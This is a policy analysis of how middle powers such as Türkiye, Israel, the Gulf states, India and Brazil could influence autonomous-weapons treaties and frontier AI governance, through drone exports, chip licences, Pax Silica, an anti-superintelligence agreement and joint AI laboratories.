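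Treaty supporters can answer the withdrawals from the landmine treaty by pointing out that it banned a whole category of weapon, whereas most proposals on autonomous weapons would ban some uses and regulate the rest. A threatened member could keep its drones and still comply, provided that people set suitable limits on their targets, area and time of operation. Finland signed Brazil's joint paper on autonomous weapons in November 2025, while it was leaving the landmine treaty, which suggests it saw a difference between the two. But campaigners also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for this ban, which frontline states would find the hardest part to accept if Russia kept such weapons.

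### How much of the drone trade a treaty would cover

Export figures give a rough idea of how much a treaty would depend on Türkiye and Israel. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2024 that Türkiye had made about 65 per cent of armed drone sales since 2018, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent, leaving about 1 per cent for everyone else, including Israel. A treaty joined by every exporter except China, the United States and Russia would cover about 66 per cent of sales, but only about 1 per cent if Türkiye also stayed out.

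This count almost certainly understates Israel's armed drone sales, because Israel discloses little about them. Israel's defence ministry put drones at about $0.8 billion of its 2025 contracts, about 44 per cent of the $1.8 billion in exports that Baykar reported for 2024. If Israel's armed drone sales had the same ratio to Türkiye's, they would add about 29 sales for every 100 in the original count. Türkiye's share would then be 65 out of 129, or about 50 per cent, and Israel's about 22 per cent.

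| Who joins, besides all smaller exporters | Coverage by the original count | Coverage with the added Israeli estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Türkiye nor Israel | About 1% | About 1% |
| Israel only | About 1% | About 23% |
| Türkiye only | About 66% | About 51% |
| Both | About 66% | About 74% |

The figures for Israel are only illustrative because they compare contracts in one year with exports in another, the Israeli total includes unarmed surveillance drones, and the original estimate counts sales regardless of size. Past sales may also be a poor guide, since customers who disliked the treaty's rules could switch to China. The Gulf monarchies have already turned to other suppliers to get around American restrictions.

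The larger limitation is that export data mostly cover drones, including the TB2 and most of its competitors, whose operators choose the targets. A treaty would therefore cover the companies that make these drones but restrict few of their current products. Loitering munitions, which come closer to the expert group's description, often fall into other categories. The data also leave out weapons that countries make for themselves, and Ukraine alone reported making more than two million drones in 2024.

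Türkiye's membership still makes a large difference in either column. A treaty with Türkiye would resemble the landmine treaty, whose members included important former exporters. Without Türkiye and Israel, its effect on trade would be closer to that of the nuclear ban, though it could still bind the armies of European members.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The dispute is hard to settle because nobody publishes reliable figures on how many weapons can select targets without human approval, or how often armies use them that way. Campaigners could build a rough register from company brochures, export announcements and battlefield wreckage, as they did for mines. They would need to start it before a treaty to be able to tell whether the treaty changed anything.

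With such a baseline, the best test would be how outsiders behave. Campaigners would have strong evidence if STM or Israel Aerospace Industries removed an autonomous mode, or added records of how a drone chose its target, because customers in member states required it. Singapore's doubts would look justified if those customers' neighbours bought the unrestricted version, or if Chinese companies took over the sales that members gave up. It would also count in the treaty's favour if it kept Finland, which decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty, and attracted Poland or South Korea.

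Some evidence will arrive by 2028, before states have to decide on a breakaway treaty. If Russia and the United States accept even one new prohibition or testing requirement in the experts' draft, waiting will have brought in states that no breakaway treaty could have. If the draft only restates existing law, the argument that a smaller treaty would fragment the rules will be much weaker, because there will be no common new rule for it to undermine.

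## Whether these states have leverage over frontier AI

Türkiye and Israel could weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons by staying outside it, because their companies make many of the drones. None of the ten governments has similar leverage over frontier AI. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, which leaves roughly 5 per cent for all other countries.

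*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model during development, but can still influence how companies deploy it. To have leverage over development, such a state must control something else that the United States or China wants and cannot easily replace, and it must be able to withhold it without hurting itself more than it hurts the great power.

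### Gulf electricity, land and money

The largest Gulf project is an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a first phase of 1 gigawatt and called the campus the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners.

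Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, which works out to roughly 3 kilowatts each. At that ratio, the first phase in Abu Dhabi would hold about 320,000 GPUs and the whole campus about 1.6 million. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that Humain's own capacity could reach several gigawatts, so the October expansion is a small part of what it hopes to build.

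American companies want these sites because the Gulf has cheap energy, and new data centres in the United States can wait years for a grid connection. But the Gulf states have leverage only if the companies have nowhere else to build, and the companies are also building in Texas, Norway and India. The Gulf has also become a riskier location, as Iranian drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026.

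The Gulf states probably get more leverage from their money than from their land. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Middle East easily had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He also worried that investors who might fund its next round would gain some soft power over the company, a concern that frontier developers rarely admit.

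The UAE's financial influence has limits. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The UAE promised in 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Even if every dollar went to AI, that would average $140 billion a year, about a fifth of the five companies' expected spending. The money matters most to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to keep raising capital from outside investors.

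### The chip licences behind the Gulf projects

Gulf data centres run mainly on American-designed chips, and the US government decides who may import them. In 2024 G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems as it secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

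The UAE then got much better terms. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that since July the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, have been able to import advanced chips without a licence. American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, can too. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's role in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the new access as a reward.

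*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, noted that the Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX. The fund had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The payment does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment, but a government hoping to copy the Emirati deal can't be sure which part of the relationship mattered.

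A later administration could withdraw the privilege, and American policy changes quickly. Washington withdrew its 2025 caps on chip exports within months and finalised another AI export rule in November 2026, according to Combs's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026). A data centre takes years to build and pay for, so its owners could face several sets of rules before they recover their money.

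The Gulf also depends heavily on Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive in November, and Hancock (2026) wrote in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the turmoil there threatened to complicate Emirati and Saudi plans.

### What India, Israel, Brazil and Türkiye could withhold

India's main asset is its users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week. Many pay nothing, and in late 2025 OpenAI began giving away a year of its cheapest subscription in India. Indian users are worth more to the company as future customers and as a source of data in Indian languages than for what they spend now.

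India has withheld its market before, banning TikTok in 2020 after a deadly border clash with China. TikTok had about 200 million Indian users, but its Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept growing elsewhere, and China did not change its border policy. An American AI service would be harder to ban because Indian software companies rely on such services. The government is currently competing for investment rather than restricting access. Its 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served the world from Indian data centres.

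India also has about a fifth of the world's chip design engineers. Many work for foreign companies, and the government cannot order emigrants home. Washington has more control over this migration than New Delhi does. In September 2025 it put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers, most of which go to Indians.

Israel's chip design is probably the hardest of these assets to replace. Nvidia's networking chips, which let thousands of GPUs work as one machine, come from Mellanox, an Israeli company Nvidia bought in 2020. Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015, designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends this kind of specialisation to middle powers, arguing that a country gains influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. But American companies own both businesses, so to use them as leverage, Israel would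 have to restrict some of its best employers in a dispute with its main ally.

Brazil has roughly a fifth of the world's known rare earth reserves, second only to China, and produces about nine-tenths of the world's niobium, but neither gives it much leverage over AI. Niobium goes mostly into steel. Data centres need rare earth magnets for fans and hard drives, but Brazil mines very little of the ore and China does about 90 per cent of the refining. The United States is trying to change that, and in 2025 its development finance agency approved a loan of up to $465 million for Serra Verde, a Brazilian rare earth mine. If Brazilian output grows, it will matter more for missiles and electric cars than for AI.

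Brazil's electricity, nearly nine-tenths of it renewable, is more useful to AI companies. In September 2025 the government offered data centres tax breaks if they reserved a tenth of their capacity for the domestic market. These states rarely attach conditions to their assets, and this one covered access to computing capacity, not what the models could do.

Türkiye has the least to withhold. Its 86 million people are a useful market, but it has no data centre projects on the scale of the Gulf states' and no important position in the chip supply chain.

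### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The United States has organised much of this dependence through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. By then, 35 countries, including many of the same ones, had also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the original declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduced no new chip policies.

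On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. A central aim is to stop sensitive knowledge from leaking, according to Israel National News's *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The table's list of signatories comes from Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

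| State | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Founding member | Signed |
| Qatar, UAE | Joined January 2026 | Signed |
| India | Joined February 2026 | Signed |
| Bahrain | Signed only the AI opportunity statement | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Not on the June 2026 list | No |
| Brazil, Türkiye | Not on the June 2026 list | No |

The June list is from Combs (2026), *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Saudi Arabia is not on it, but had already negotiated a substantial AI deal with the US government, according to Gulf News' *Major move*.

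Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE signed the opportunity statement, which makes it harder for its signatories to support strict limits. It commits them to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Washington may also demand exclusivity. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported on a draft State Department letter warning countries that they could not belong to both the American group and China's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. China had launched its group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July with 29 founding members. Brookings notes that the draft does not name China and rules out any "duplicative" initiative whose expectations conflict with Washington's, so it could also cover a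 project that middle powers set up. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted observers who called the demand coercive.

The United States can restrict access to AI models as well as chips. According to Brookings, Washington ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. An Indian bank or an Emirati ministry that had built its systems on either model would have suddenly lost access to it.

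### China's draft export controls

China would have been the obvious alternative supplier, but on 16 October 2026 it proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

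Under China's export controls, a Saudi company could still use a Chinese model running in China, or download one that its developer had already published. But if it wanted more control over its system, it could need Beijing's permission to install an unpublished Chinese model in Riyadh, the arrangement that would best protect it from being cut off. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, so the controls may be light. They still give Beijing a legal way to withhold China's best models, as Washington can withhold chips.

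### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal for using middle powers' combined weight comes from Amadori and co-authors, who want governments to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. They argue that middle powers cannot win a race to build it. Without an agreement, such states can only ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after winning, a strategy the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". The plan would work as follows:

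1. Governments sign an agreement that takes effect only when its members represent at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Early signatories would therefore not have to face a superpower alone.
2. Members accept limits on dangerous AI research, with checks on compliance.
3. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
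4. If anyone outside the system crosses an agreed red line, all members respond together with a penalty fixed in advance. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to sanctions and finally to complete economic isolation.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

According to the proposal, the trade barriers would make membership more attractive as the group grows. Eventually the United States or China could badly damage its rival by joining, so each would have a reason to join first.

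The plan's checks draw on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about the dangers of AI. The draft would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and verify what their owners do with them. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, whereas Amadori and co-authors' plan would start without them.

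The entry threshold is easy to test with approximate GDP and population figures for 2025.

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten states covered here | About 9% | About 22% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada | About 29% | About 9% | No |
| The same rich economies plus India | About 32% | About 27% | Yes |

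India is close to pivotal for reaching the population threshold. Without it, the rich economies would need several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together.

Enforcement depends more on the rich economies. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea make the lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American industry needs. Withholding these would hurt American developers far more than anything India or the Gulf could do. But Brookings advises against using them to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation it wants middle powers to avoid. Even a complete embargo would work slowly, since chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep running.

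The plan also assumes that governments can detect forbidden research inside countries that have not agreed to inspections, and that they believe superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify the sacrifices. The provision on self-defence is the weakest part. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run hardly fits that description. The countries concerned also have nuclear weapons, so a member that took the clause literally might start the war it was trying to prevent. Amadori and co-authors concede that even economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes it is close to winning, so the plan depends on governments acting early.

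### Building a frontier model together

Other proposals would have middle powers pool resources to build AI, giving them an alternative when a foreign supplier sets unacceptable terms. Abecassis and colleagues suggest combining computing centres, recruiting leading researchers back from abroad, and sharing specialised data. Partners would jointly train base models and compete on reliability, which hospitals and banks may value more than raw ability. K. VijayRaghavan, a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, co-wrote the proposal.

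*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site about the same plan, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries save most by sharing that part. If a model cost $3 billion to train, ten equal partners would pay $300 million each, and each could then run it within its own borders. With federated learning, national centres can contribute to training without sending their data abroad.

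Public AI's *Airbus for AI* models its version on the European aircraft maker that governments created to compete with Boeing. A related article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes a joint public-private laboratory that would publish its base models for anyone to use. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, and lists India among the partners Europe should seek. Brookings' narrower plan concentrates on robots and industrial systems. Members would receive access in proportion to their contributions, major decisions would need a supermajority, and governments would commit in advance to buying the products.

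These plans assume that a shared laboratory can keep up. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who grew up in India or France and now work in California, so it is a better measure of how many might be persuaded to move than of how many are available. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European funding instruments could provide tens of billions. Japan's new Noetra project, which Brookings proposes as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even it would remain exposed to American export rules.

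In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that a country seeking real independence has to compete at the frontier, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He also thinks middle powers are poorly set up to compete there. Forethought, a research group, advises them not to build their own frontier models.

A joint model would not limit anyone else's AI either. It could put India or Brazil in a better position to demand limits, but it would also add another developer with a reason to race. If the laboratory published its models, as the Taipei Times article proposes, other countries could not recall them. Governments that want protection from American suppliers may therefore end up working against the plan to prevent superintelligence.

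### Who would pay, and who would leave

Joining an embargo on American AI would be very costly for India. Its software and IT services industry earned more than $200 billion from exports in the year to March 2025, over half of it from the United States. American retaliation against that industry would cost India far more than it could expect to gain from limits that its government has never requested. Joining a shared laboratory would cost India much less, especially if the partners let it keep its membership of Pax Silica.

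The UAE has even less reason to join an agreement against superintelligence. The Abu Dhabi campus is a bet that American companies will want more computing power every year, and a treaty limiting training would reduce the site's value. The UAE also needs American missile defences, as the 2026 war showed. It could more easily pay for a joint model, but as an investor it already has access to several American ones.

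Türkiye is harder to predict because it has accepted heavy penalties before, most recently when it bought Russian air defence missiles, but has also given way. In August 2018 the United States doubled tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium during a dispute over an imprisoned American pastor. The lira fell sharply, and a Turkish court released the pastor that October. Türkiye seems willing to accept penalties to keep control over its own weapons, but it has shown no sign of caring as much about limiting other countries' AI models.

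The United States could therefore split a coalition by offering one member a bilateral deal, and it already has ways to do so. The July rule gave the UAE access to chips without licences, Saudi Arabia has its own agreement, and the San Francisco Declaration brings India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE into working groups with Washington. China can offer membership of its own organisation and cheap models. Each new deal makes the coalition less useful to its remaining members.

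Supporters of the Amadori plan suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but accept that these would not be enough unless leaders were deeply convinced that superintelligence could destroy their countries. That condition is reasonable, but none of the ten governments currently appears to meet it. Most of them signed the New Delhi summit declaration, which did not mention risk.

### Cases where a great power changed course

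The clearest example of a middle power influencing a great power's AI policy is the July 2026 rule for the UAE. The rule changed American law, and the Commerce Department cited the UAE's conduct as a reason. But the UAE obtained more AI chips by helping Washington in a war, not by threatening to withhold anything. It also had allies in the United States, since Nvidia and the cloud companies wanted the sales.

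Brazil's dispute with X, Elon Musk's social network, shows the leverage a large market can have over a foreign technology company. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for more than a month, until the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. When President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025, he cited the treatment of American social media companies among other complaints. Brazil did not withdraw its court's rulings, and in November Washington exempted coffee and beef, which had become more expensive for American shoppers. India gave way more readily, dropping its 6 per cent tax on online advertising in April 2025 during trade talks with Washington.

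These cases suggest that a middle power can change how an American company behaves within that country's borders, and that the country may then face pressure from the American government. No public case shows one of the ten states persuading the United States or China to limit what its frontier models can do. Washington reversed the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but Brookings does not attribute the reversal to any foreign government.

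### The optimists' reply and how to test it

Optimists answer that the great powers need help because they are competing with each other. Forethought argues that the United States could lose to China in developing superintelligence or in the industrial expansion that might follow, so middle powers should help the American side and demand something in return before their help loses its value. This approach is more realistic than an embargo because it rewards Washington for cooperating, and it fits what the UAE has already done.

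*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a related argument that American allies with chips, talent and money could threaten to put these into a joint project of their own unless the United States let them join its project. According to the paper, the threat is probably not fully credible, since East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, but it might still give the allies some influence. The ten states are in a weaker position because they do not control advanced chip production.

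Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, India and Türkiye have less to fear from losing an American licence. But the argument also weakens the case for the Amadori plan, which relies on export controls enforced by much less powerful governments.

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the American group against critics who call it unfocused and too centred on the United States. Members could also use it to shape the rules from inside, as the UAE has begun to do. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, the UAE proposed a platform to verify the location, control and use of American AI chips. The platform would reassure Washington that the chips are not reaching China. Inspectors could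 later use similar technology to check compliance with limits on training, and a government that had hosted a working version would have something neither great power had. For now, this is probably the most promising contribution any of the ten could make to arms control on frontier AI.

The optimists would have good evidence if the UAE made access to the Abu Dhabi campus conditional on safety tests and OpenAI or another tenant agreed, or if India did the same for access to its market. The evidence would be even stronger if a member of Pax Silica got a limit on dangerous capabilities added to one of its texts, or if a group of middle powers founded a joint laboratory and all stayed in it after Washington offered one of them a better deal.

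The sceptics' case would be stronger if the State Department sent its letter and India or the UAE dropped an independent project in response. A revoked chip licence would be an even better test. If the UAE then threatened to withdraw its money from American AI companies and Washington restored the licence, that would show that the UAE had real leverage. If the UAE instead accepted new conditions, as G42 did in 2024, that would show that it depended more on the United States than the United States did on it.
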